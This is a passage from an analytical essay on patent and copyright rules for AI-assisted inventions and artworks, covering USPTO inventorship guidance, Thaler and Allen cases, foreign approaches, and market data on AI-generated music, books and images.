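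The last principle rules out the basis on which Thaler had claimed his patents. According to Mondaq's *Will the Real Inventor Please Stand Up*, the office also reminded applicants that their duty of candour required them to disclose any information suggesting that an AI system had made a contribution credited to a named person.

On 28 November 2025 the office withdrew all of this. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) links the change to an executive order in which President Trump told agencies to revise earlier policies to promote American leadership in AI. The two-page replacement, USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), argues that the *Pannu* test determines who counts as a joint inventor, and that an AI system cannot be one because it is not a person. It concludes that when a single human uses an AI system, joint inventorship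 does not arise, and the only question is whether that human conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. The notice does not mention any duty to disclose the use of AI, though the general duty of candour still applies.

The office now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, much as CONTU compared the computer to a typewriter in 1978. It accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas", but says they remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. In support, it cites the Supreme Court's 1853 judgment that Samuel Morse could take advice from scientists and still be the inventor of his telegraph.

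That precedent is of limited help because Morse's advisers gave him information that he used in his own invention. If one of them had given him the finished design, the adviser would have been the inventor. When a machine produces the finished design, calling the machine a tool does not show that the person who received the design conceived any of it.

Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, think the law has not changed. They compare the new guidance to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where officials enforce the same rules differently, and they expect examiners to grant patents more readily. Yet for someone who works alone with an AI system, the newer test is stricter on paper, even though the office is in effect less interested in checking that applicants meet it. Such a person must now have known every element of the claimed invention clearly enough that only ordinary skill was needed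 to put it into practice, whereas in 2024 a significant share of the idea was enough.

Neither document binds a court. The 2024 notice stated that it lacked the force of law, and judges had still not ruled on the 2025 approach by November 2026, according to a Nixon Peabody alert summarised in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The law firm expects defendants in patent suits to argue more and more often that an invention had no human inventor.

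### One patent, claim by claim

Inventorship is judged separately for each claim, so one conversation with an AI system can produce some claims that have a human inventor and others that don't. Suppose the battery chemist types, "Find a coating that makes my electrodes last longer." The system suggests alumina and gives a thickness and a method for applying it. She supplied only the goal, so a claim to that coating probably has no human inventor.

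Now suppose she has worked out from her failed cells that the liquid inside the battery is attacking the electrode. She thinks an alumina layer two to five nanometres thick would block the liquid but let the lithium through, so she asks the system to calculate how the layer would behave across that range. The calculation confirms her idea, and she is the inventor, just as she would be if a colleague had done the calculation.

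The system then produces two suggestions she didn't ask for: mixing a little zirconium into the layer, and applying the layer by an unusual method that would also work on other materials. She likes both, and her lawyer puts everything into one application.

| Claim | What the chemist contributed | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumina layer, after the vague prompt | The goal | Probably fails | Probably fails |
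| Alumina layer, after the specific prompt | The material and the range of thickness | Passes | Passes |
| The same layer with zirconium | The layer but not the zirconium | Probably passes | Uncertain |
| The method of applying it | Nothing | Fails | Fails |

The two tests can give different results for the zirconium claim. The claim includes her whole layer, so her contribution is easily significant. But she did not think of the zirconium, and a strict judge could hold that she never conceived the complete invention. A more lenient judge could say that she took an idea from a tool and settled on the final combination herself.

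Someone who gave an AI a vague prompt might still be able to claim the resulting method if she did more work on it. The law firm Nixon Peabody says she should be able to show creative selection or testing after the prompt. For example, if the method failed at first and she found the temperature at which it works, she could claim the improved version as her own.

If the examiner notices the problem, the damage is small. Under the 2024 guidance, examiners were to reject each claim that lacked a human contributor, and the company could delete the method and keep the rest. But the examiner may not notice, because the finished application has the chemist's name on it and the office presumes that the named inventor is the right one.

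The danger arises when the company later sues a rival and the rival's lawyers demand her conversations with the system. In 2024 the office took the view that a single claim without a significant human contribution makes inventorship improper for the entire patent. Nixon Peabody draws the same warning from a court decision, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, and calls such a claim a "poison pill" for the others. A company that left out a human co-inventor can often correct the patent by adding the name, but when the contribution came from an AI system, there is no person to add.

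A court might not go so far. The Patent Act also provides that one invalid claim does not invalidate the others, and the chemist's company would surely rely on that. The company would be in much worse trouble if the rival proved that she had lied about who invented the method, because a court can refuse to enforce an entire patent obtained by deceiving the office. A cautious company would put the method in a separate application or keep it secret.

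Rich and Borella advise inventors to sketch or describe their idea before opening an AI tool, to save their prompts and the replies, and to record what they changed. This is sound advice for honest inventors, but such records can also support a false claim. A chemist could ask the system for a solution on her own phone in the evening and write it up in her laboratory notebook as her own idea the next morning.

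### What the rule protects

The American patent office argued in 2024 that an inventor should be human because Congress created patents to encourage people to invent, and a machine needs no encouragement. If the office granted patents on inventions to which no person had contributed much, it would be "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity", and people would need permission to build on it. Requiring a human inventor also makes it harder to file machine-made applications by the thousand. On this view, the rule ensures that every patent comes from something a person did and can be questioned about.

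The reply is that the rule governs the name on the form and has little effect on who does the inventing. The British office lacks the resources to investigate. The American office presumes that applicants are telling the truth, and Rich and Borella think it is unlikely to look into inventorship before or after granting a patent. Thaler was refused a patent after saying that a machine had invented his container. If he had named himself as the inventor and not mentioned DABUS, he would probably have faced only the ordinary questions about whether the container was new and not obvious. The rule therefore gives applicants a reason not to disclose a machine's role, a problem Pamela Samuelson had warned about in copyright in 1986.

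Nobody knows how common such concealment is, and successful concealment leaves no trace in the records. While Thaler was in court, companies patented discoveries they had made with AI and listed their scientists as the inventors, according to R&D World. Listing the scientists will often be correct. In 2020 researchers at MIT used a neural network to screen more than 100 million compounds and found that halicin, originally a potential diabetes drug, kills resistant bacteria. The researchers set the network to look for antibiotics, and under the 2024 principles, scientists who train a model for a particular purpose and then test what it finds have a good claim to be the inventors.

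The claim is weaker in newer work. In February 2026 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI described how GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had designed and run more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins and cut the production cost by 40 percent from the previous best. The model proposed the most important change of ingredient before it had access to the internet or to a recent paper containing the same idea. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people had improved the ingredients and made judgments that the model could not. Nobody had to name an inventor, because there was no patent application. If the company had tried to patent that one change of ingredient, it would have struggled to find a person who conceived it.

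R&D World describes a common pattern in which people set the objective and judge the results, while the machine does more of the work in between. Under American law, having a goal does not count as conception, and recognising a good result does not necessarily make someone an inventor. A court that applied both rules strictly could find that many valuable patents have no inventor.

The possibility of a lawsuit gives the rule some force, because rivals will look hardest at the most valuable patents and can demand a company's stored prompts as evidence. But few patents ever reach a court, and a mass filer who collects modest fees from small businesses can settle before anyone reads his prompts. The rule is therefore much more likely to restrain careful companies with valuable inventions than the mass filers who most worry its supporters.

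### Other possible rules

Abbott would let applicants name a machine as the inventor when it did the work. In the British case, he and his colleagues argued that the owner of an AI system should be entitled to patent what it invents, and that the application need not name a human inventor. The machine would hold no rights, and its owner would hold the patent as an employer does for an employee's invention. Scientists could no longer take credit for a machine's idea, and the public would learn how often machines invent. The patent's financial incentive would go to the people who pay for the machines, who can respond to it.

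Abbott's rule is weakest on ownership. Thaler owned DABUS, but the battery chemist rents her system from a large AI company. Unless her contract provided otherwise, a rule that favoured the machine's owner could give the AI company the rights to her coating. Lawmakers could give ownership to the user instead, but then anyone with a subscription could claim whatever the system produced, without having conceived any of it. Abbott's rule would thus remove one of the few obstacles to mass filing. Patent offices would have to limit filings through fees and the higher standard for obviousness that Abbott also wants.

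Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, propose a rule they call functional equivalence: if reasonable efforts cannot establish where an idea came from, the law should treat human and machine contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights. Modern AI systems, they note, behave unpredictably, change course as their users respond and adapt to them over time. After months of this, a researcher may have steered the system towards an insight that neither would have reached alone, and no record could show how much each contributed. In patent law, the inventor of record would be the person who directed the work and reduced the invention to practice, even if the AI system supplied the decisive insight.

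This would spare the chemist an argument about who thought of the zirconium, and it describes long collaborations better than the comparison with laboratory equipment does. But many cases are simpler. Her prompt was vague and the system's answer was complete, so it is hard to see why the coating's origin should count as unclear. The requirement to reduce the invention to practice may not add much either, because under American law an applicant can meet it by filing an application that describes the invention well enough. To keep out mass filers, lawmakers would have to require that somebody actually build or test the invention.

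A default for unclear cases also gives applicants a reason to keep poor records. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring applicants to disclose which systems they used and for which claims, and to keep their prompts in case of a dispute. Applicants would no longer lose the patent by admitting the machine's part, so most of their motive for hiding it would disappear. Some motive would remain, because the disclosure could give an examiner evidence that the coating was obvious.

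The remaining option is to leave machine inventions unpatented, which is already the result of a strict reading of American law. Anyone could then make the battery, and drivers would get it more cheaply. This seems fair for an invention that took an afternoon of computing, but not for a drug that still needs years of trials. A company could also keep a manufacturing method secret, as Nixon Peabody suggests for inventions with no clear human inventor. The public would then get neither the explanation that a patent requires nor the right to use the method when the patent expires. This option also depends more than the others on applicants' honesty, because a company that admits the machine's part loses the whole patent.

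## From 2018: whether machine-made works get copyright

Around the time he applied for his container and light patents, Stephen Thaler also tried to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of railway tracks running under overgrown arches. On the form he listed the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office dated the application to November 2018, while *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling against him, dates it to May 2019.

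The Office refused because no human being had created the picture. Thaler agreed that no human had created it but challenged the rule that one must, saying that court opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle a question about computers. He also argued that the law treats companies as authors of their employees' work, so it could treat him as the author of his machine's work. The Office's Review Board rejected this second argument in February 2022 because Thaler had no contract with the machine. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023.

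In court, Thaler added that he had instructed and directed the machine, which would have made him the author in the ordinary way. This was probably his best argument, but he had already told the Office twice that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, and the judge held that he had raised the claim too late. As with the container, he lost the chance to win as a person who had used a machine because he was determined to get a ruling on machines themselves.

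### The appeal

The Copyright Act never defines "author", so Judge Patricia Millett worked out the meaning from the rest of the Act. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and so must be able to own property. The copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights then pass to a widow, widower or children. Transferring a copyright requires a signature. Joint authors must intend to combine their work. Machines appear in the Act only as things that people own, use and repair.

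Millett argued that these provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human, but she did not claim that any one of them settles the matter. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women could count as authors even though the law barred them from owning the copyrights in their books.

She also relied on history. In the 1960s the Copyright Office had asked whether a person or a machine had conceived a work, and in 1973 it wrote a rule that works must originate with a "human agent". Because Congress kept the word "author" in the 1976 Act, the court inferred that Congress had accepted the Office's meaning. CONTU's comparison of the computer to a typewriter is weaker support, because the commission published it two years after the Act. Millett answered that the commission had taken a similar view in earlier meetings, and that Congress did not change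 the authorship rules when it amended the Act in 1980.

The court rejected Thaler's comparison with companies because the Act says an employer is "considered" the author. It read that word to mean that a human employee's authorship passes to the employer, which requires a human author to begin with.

Thaler warned that the rule would discourage people from building and running creative machines. The judges replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people can still get copyright in what they make with AI assistance. This does not fully answer him, because someone who builds a machine that works alone gets no copyright in its pictures. But the judges said such arguments were for Congress to consider.

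The judges left three questions open: whether the Constitution also requires a human author, whether Thaler was the author because he had made and used the machine, and how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work. Without an answer to the first, it is unclear whether Congress could give copyright to AI-generated works. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary that welcomes the ruling, says its practical effect will be "thin" because these questions remain open.

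Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether a work can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*. On 2 March 2026 the justices declined to hear the case. The government's lawyers had urged them to decline, while people on both sides of the wider debate had asked for a ruling, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The justices gave no reasons, as Bomboy (2026) notes in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Their refusal does not mean they agreed with Millett, and other appeals courts can still rule differently. None seems likely to, since American courts have already decided that a monkey was not the author of a photograph it took of itself, and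 that natural forces were not the author of a wildflower garden.

### How much a person must do

Most people who make pictures with AI type a description, look at the result and try again. The question of whether someone using a machine can be an author is much older than AI. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a camera had made it. The Supreme Court upheld the copyright because the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. So a person can be the author of a picture that a machine physically produced if they determined what it looks like.

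The Copyright Office first applied this idea to modern image generators when it reviewed *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova. It registered the book in 2022, then learned that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covers Kashtanova's text and the way she selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. A month later it told applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that was more than trivial and to say what a person had contributed.

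In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office set out its position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, after receiving more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether AI-generated works can be copyrighted. It saw no need for a new law. Using AI to remove a crowd from a film scene or to brainstorm song ideas does not affect a work's copyright. A person's own drawing keeps its protection if it remains visible in the output, and a person's creative changes to the output or creative arrangements of it are also protected. But the Office concluded that, with the systems then generally available, prompts alone were not enough to give the user copyright in the output.

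To show why, officials asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also included many instructions about fog, lighting and focus. The picture had the cat and the pipe but not the requested "highly detailed wood". The prompt did not mention the cat's breed or pose, so the system filled them in. It also added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When officials entered the same prompt again, they got a very different picture.

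The Office compares prompting to commissioning a painting. A customer who gives a painter detailed directions supplies ideas, which copyright does not protect, while the painter turns them into a particular picture. The Office likens revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, and considers choosing a favourite from the results no more an act of authorship than choosing a painting in a gallery.

Pamela Samuelson, who had favoured users as owners in 1986, disagreed, together with two other law professors, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag. They told the Office that a person should count as the author if her prompt is detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception. Others pointed out that Jackson Pollock did not control where each drop of paint landed, and that a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running does not control the animals. The Office answered that Pollock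 chose the colours and layers and moved his own arm, and that the photographer chose the angle and exposure. It accepted randomness if the person still controls most of what the audience sees.

This is a reasonable test, but it is hard to apply consistently. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* (2026) mentions that in 2025 the maker of the image tool Invoke obtained a registration for a picture built entirely from AI-generated pieces. About 35 times, he had marked part of the picture, had the system redo it, and kept the version he wanted. The Office accepted this as selection and arrangement. The only clear difference between this and choosing among hundreds of whole pictures, which doesn't count as authorship, is that someone who works patch by patch decides where things go. Mukherjee and Chang's rule of functional equivalence would avoid such distinctions when nobody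 can separate the contributions.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register its copyright that September, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The examiner knew he had used Midjourney only because the prize had made national news.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in the lawsuit that followed, Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney produced four pictures each time. He picked one, asked for variations, chose again, and then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office offered to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney picture, but he refused. He also declined to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure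 to explaining a magic trick.

Allen sued in September 2024. According to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026), he says the Office applies a double standard because photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture, while AI users must show precise control. In reply, the Office cites Midjourney's warning in its instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. It also cites the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes.

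These examples show that short prompts leave most of a picture undecided. They are weaker evidence about Allen, who worked on his picture for much longer. But since he kept his prompts secret, nobody can compare what he asked for with what he got, which seems a fair reason for him to lose.

Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 25 November 2026. Even a clear ruling might not settle much about current tools. The U.S. Copyright Office concedes in a footnote that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users change an existing picture by describing the changes in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to move the lamp to the left and turn the dress green determines more of the picture than Allen could in 2022, and the Office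 said in its 2025 report that better control might call for a different answer.

In May 2026 Ankit Sahni filed a similar suit over his picture *Suryast*. He had photographed a sunset and had software repaint it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. According to Mondaq, his facts may be better than Allen's, because he started from his own photograph and it is unclear what he would have to disclaim. He would presumably have to disclaim the brushwork, which the software produced. If either man wins, the court might do no more than order the Office to reconsider his case more carefully.

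### One picture book, made four ways

Suppose a writer in Ohio wants to publish a picture book about a fox who is afraid of water. She could have an AI system write and illustrate the whole book from a single prompt. She could write the story and lay out the pages herself but generate the pictures from prompts, as Kashtanova did. She could draw every page in pencil and have the system colour and finish her drawings. Or she could generate the pictures from prompts and then spend weeks repainting them, giving the fox a new face and replacing most of the backgrounds.

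| How she makes the book | What she owns in the United States | What anyone may copy |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Nothing | The whole book |
| Her text and layout, pictures from prompts | The text, and her selection and arrangement of the pictures | Any single picture |
| Her text, layout and pencil drawings, finished by the system | The text, the layout, and her drawings as far as they remain visible | The colours and details the system added |
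| Her text and layout, pictures from prompts that she repaints | The text, the layout and her repainting | Whatever is left of the original pictures |

If a writer illustrates her story about a fox with pictures generated from prompts and does not change them, a stranger could put the fox on a mug, but could not sell a book that combined her story with the same pictures in the same order. According to Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Generated Works*, repainting the fox's face would protect the new face only if the changes were creative enough to count as original, which depends on the case. Correcting the colour of a paw would not be enough.

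The unprotected parts may be free to use only in theory. When the artist registers the repainted book, she can describe the machine-made parts she isn't claiming in a few words, without marking them on the page. A mug maker who wants to use the river behind the fox can't tell from the register whether she or the system painted it. He could be sued if he guesses wrong, so a cautious mug maker won't use any of the page.

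### The same book abroad

In China, people who wrote prompts could own the resulting pictures too. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court considered a portrait of a young woman that Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted online. Liu, a blogger, removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court found that Li was the author because he had made enough aesthetic choices in selecting and ordering his prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting them until he was satisfied. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

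The two countries draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of software. Li showed the Beijing court that changing a prompt or a setting changed the picture, which suggested that his choices mattered. American officials showed that the picture also changed when a prompt was repeated, suggesting that the user's choices left most of it open. Both points are true. A user can often get an identical picture by fixing the random number that the software starts from, but that gives her no more control over the fox's face. The countries disagree about how many of a picture's features a person must have decided on, which no one can settle by experimenting with prompts.

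Chinese courts have since asked for more proof of how a picture was made. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped structure whose maker could show how he had revised his prompts and then edited the result in Photoshop. A court in Zhangjiagang denied protection to pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer had no original record of how he made them and could not reproduce them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court also denied protection to a picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had re-enacted the process, but the court did not accept this as evidence of how he had originally made the picture.

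The Chinese approach gives the writer a reason to keep her prompts and drafts. It also gives her less reason to hide the machine's part, since she can admit it and still own the pictures. Its weakness is that software can log 600 automatic revisions as easily as a patient person can make that many. Judges would therefore have to examine what changed between drafts and why, which would take far more time than a $70 dispute justifies.

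Since 2023, Ukraine's copyright law has given a separate right to "non-original objects" that a program generates without a person's direct participation, if they differ from similar existing objects. The right belongs to the program's owner or licensed user and lasts 25 years, counted from the year after the object was made. It covers copying and sale but does not include a right to be named as author. The fox book made from a single prompt would qualify in Ukraine but not in the United States. Unlike Britain's 1988 rule, the Ukrainian law does not call anybody the author, so it avoids the contradiction of an original work that nobody originated. But 25 years is still a generous term for output that may require only a one-sentence prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office considered a similar right and concluded that nobody had made the case for it.

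The European Union has no such right and shows little sign of wanting one. Italy amended its copyright law in September 2025 to say that it protects works of the human intellect, including those made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. In February 2026 a Munich court refused protection to three logos that a man had made with prompts, but it accepted that prompts could be enough if the user's creative choices dominated the result. That is slightly more generous than the American position. In March the European Parliament said in a non-binding resolution that content generated entirely by AI should remain outside copyright.

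In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in a dispute about furniture that an author's free choices must be visible in the object itself. This test works well for a table, because everyone agrees that a person designed it and only the quality of the choices is in doubt. A generated picture shows many choices about pose, light and colour, but viewers cannot tell whether a person or the AI made them. European judges will probably also have to ask for evidence of how a picture was made, as Chinese courts do.

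### Does refusing copyright keep illustrators in work?

Many supporters of the human authorship requirement, like those who want Britain to repeal its clause, hope that refusing copyright to machine-made works will protect human creators' incomes. A publisher that wants to own the copyright in its pictures would have a reason to pay a person to make them.

Suppose an illustrator would charge $6,000 for the fox book, and a system could produce the pictures for $100. A publisher thinking only about money would hire the illustrator if the exclusive right to her pictures were worth more than the $5,900 difference. The right might be worth that much to a publisher planning toys and a television series, because without it a rival could use the same fox. For most picture books it probably isn't, because the publisher owns the story and the arrangement of the pages either way, so nobody else can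 sell copies of the book. Without the right, the publisher couldn't stop people from reusing single pictures, but few would want to.

The publisher can also pay an artist $500 to repaint the fox on each page, which would bring the total to $600 and give the publisher copyright in the repainted fox. The rule would then have kept someone in work, but for a twelfth of the illustrator's fee. If the fox becomes a brand, trademark law can stop competitors from using it in ways that confuse customers, even if a machine drew it.

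Critics reply, as Goold's reviewer did, that unprotected machine pictures will undercut human ones. A 2026 case in Pennsylvania illustrates this concern, though it involved an ordinary photograph. A puppy seller used Nick Vedros's photograph of a dog on a weighing scale in its blog without paying him. The seller argued that AI could have produced a similar picture, according to PetaPixel's *'AI Could Have Made It,' Blogger Claims After Photographer Sues* (2026). The judge rejected this argument, so human work does not lose its copyright just because a machine could make something like it. But a seller who uses an AI-generated picture instead will usually owe the photographer nothing.

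Giving copyright to machine-made pictures would not have helped Vedros much. The puppy seller could still have generated its own picture of a dog for a few cents, and would have owned it too. Machine-made pictures are cheap mainly because they cost so little to make, and copyright would not change that. The critics are right that the rule does not stop machines from undercutting people, but the lack of copyright probably does not cause much of the undercutting. It matters most for pictures that many people want to reuse. Sellers have also put large numbers of machine-made books and songs on the market since 2022 without waiting to learn whether they could own the copyright.

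A clearer benefit to human creators is that the rule denies companies a basis for mass copyright claims against them. If every generated picture had copyright, a company could produce ten million pictures of foxes, post them online and demand payment from illustrators whose foxes looked similar. Copyright forbids only copying, so an illustrator who had never seen the company's picture would not have infringed. But she would have to convince a court of that, and many people would pay a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble.

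The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies largely on applicants to say honestly how they made their work. PC Gamer describes the system as running "more or less on the honor system". The Office has granted thousands of registrations for works made using AI, but it cannot count the applicants who used AI without saying so. It found out that Kashtanova and Allen had used AI because their work had attracted attention. If an unknown illustrator had submitted Allen's picture with the same form, the Office would probably have registered it in full.

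As with patents, a lawsuit may expose a lie in the application. Registration creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, but a court can disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly left out something that would have led the Office to refuse. This is a real risk for someone registering a valuable character, but there is almost no risk for a book that sells 300 copies.

Some of the burden may fall on honest illustrators. If defendants routinely claim that a picture came from a machine, an artist who painted every page by hand will need sketches and dated drafts to prove that she did. An artist who works on paper and throws her sketches away could find it harder to defend her copyright than a Midjourney user who saved everything.

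## From 2022: machine-made books, music and pictures in the market

Deezer, a French music streaming service, received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, according to Wendel (2026) in a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. On peak days they made up more than half of all new music. In early 2025 the company counted about 18,000 a day, or 18 percent, Simpson reported in *Daily deliveries keep increasing*. AI-generated tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. The rate across its whole catalogue was 8 percent, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026).

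The fraud works because streaming services divide subscription money according to what gets played. Someone can upload thousands of songs, have software play each one a few dozen times and collect royalties without any listeners. If AI tracks get 3 percent of plays and 85 percent of those are fake, real plays of AI music make up less than half a percent of all plays.

These figures come from Deezer's own detector, which it also sells to other companies. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, so the small audience partly reflects its own policy, and AI tracks might do much better on a service that recommended them. Deezer also checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined in October and found that nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track. Yet in the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74 percent of streaming users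 thought they had none. The two groups aren't the same, and a single track in a large library was enough to count, but many people evidently listen to AI music without knowing it.

### Novels, web pages and pictures

E-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text, according to Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026). According to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026), Amazon said its internal figures did not show that much growth but would not share them.

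AI-written novels have found far more buyers than AI-generated songs have found listeners. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels from 2023 to 2026 and matched them to daily sales records from a major publisher. Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20 percent of titles and 12.1 percent of sales. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. The most successful one took in $643,000 from 80,431 copies. (The study found a smaller share of AI books than Reimers and Waldfogel did partly because it left out books that hardly sold, and nonfiction, where AI is more common.)

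The cost to human novelists is harder to estimate. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. That comparison probably exaggerates the damage, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. At first it includes only a few new books, which usually sell best, and over time it includes more older ones.

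A fairer comparison counts only each book's advance orders and first three months of sales. On that measure, the average novel with no AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. It earned 35 percent more in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror and was the last genre AI reached. This is the pattern you would expect if AI books were taking money from human ones, but genres differ in many other ways, and the researchers accept that they have found an association rather than a proven cause.

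Estimates of AI's share of web text range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers count different things. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Averaging the results of three detectors, it found that about half of new articles were mostly AI-generated, a share that has hardly changed since early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covered old and new pages in all languages and corrected for detector errors. It estimated that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The two results are compatible because the share among all pages can keep rising for years after the share among new pages has levelled off.

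The Pew Research Center's figure is harder to reconcile with theirs. The Next Web (2026) reported that Pew found signs of AI authorship on about 10 percent of English-language pages in July, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared. Pew used the same archive and one of the same detectors as Visokay and colleagues, who found that English pages contain more AI text than others. The discrepancy may arise partly because Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, without correcting for those it missed.

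None of these studies measured what people read. The most heavily linked sites had the least AI text, at 11.6 percent of pages, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, such as a dog-walking service's and a roofing contractor's. Readers who mostly visit well-known sites probably see less AI text than the averages suggest.

The clearest evidence of harm to human creators comes from pictures, where researchers had comparison groups. In December 2022 a large stock-image site began accepting AI images in some categories but not in others, such as those involving brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) found that where the site allowed AI images, buyers had more choice and total sales rose by 39 percent, while the number of active artists who did not use AI fell by about 23 percent.

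*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines how the launch of an image generator in October 2022 affected artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. The generator could draw a good single picture but struggled to keep a character consistent across panels, so the study compared illustrators with comic artists. The launch led illustrators who did not use AI to post 10.1 percent fewer works, and those who linked to commercial sites to post 14.3 percent fewer. Viewers also bookmarked their pictures less. Illustrators cut back most if they drew characters that AI users had posted many pictures of, such as Pokémon.

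### Can people tell, and do they mind?

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet such as Emily Dickinson and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. People identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the machine's poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but rated poems lower when told that a machine had written them. The machine's poems may have benefited from being easier to understand at first sight, since most participants did not read poetry regularly.

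Expert readers were harder to please at first. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had writers with graduate training and leading AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers who did not know the source strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, and the experts came to prefer its passages for both style and quality. These passages were short, however, and a novel is much harder to sustain.

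Deezer's best-known result is that 97 percent of 9,000 people failed to distinguish two AI songs from a real one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, random guessing would have produced a pass rate of about 12 percent, so 3 percent is suspiciously low. Deezer may have chosen unusually deceptive songs or counted "don't know" as a failure. The result shows that AI songs can fool people, but it is a poor measure of how often they do.

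Amazon sales provide a rougher blind test, in which people spend their own money, because none of the 14,419 novels studied disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books with no AI text earned about twice as much per title as books with a substantial amount. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that differences between the novelists explain most of the gap in readership between AI and non-AI books, so a skilled novelist who uses AI may still do well.

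### Better stories that resemble each other

AI could make creative works more alike even if it improves each one. In one experiment, about 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some of them with ideas from an AI system. When writers could request up to five ideas, judges rated their stories as about 8 percent more novel than stories written without help, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more.

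On the stock-image site, variety rose by 28 to 35 percent after AI images arrived, depending on how Goldberg and Lam measured it, so a market need not follow the same pattern as the experiment. The writers in the experiment all consulted the same kind of system about a few set topics, while the site's new sellers were looking for gaps in the market. The number of new images also rose by 78 percent, and a market can offer more variety in total even if the typical new picture is less original.

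Commercial fiction was also fairly uniform before AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the share of each book made up of unusual phrases that already appeared in a few older books. The average was 41.6 percent for bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37.2 percent for self-published bestsellers with none, and 19.1 percent for novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. AI seems to be reinforcing a habit of reusing phrases that the market already rewarded.

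### When people and machines sell in the same market

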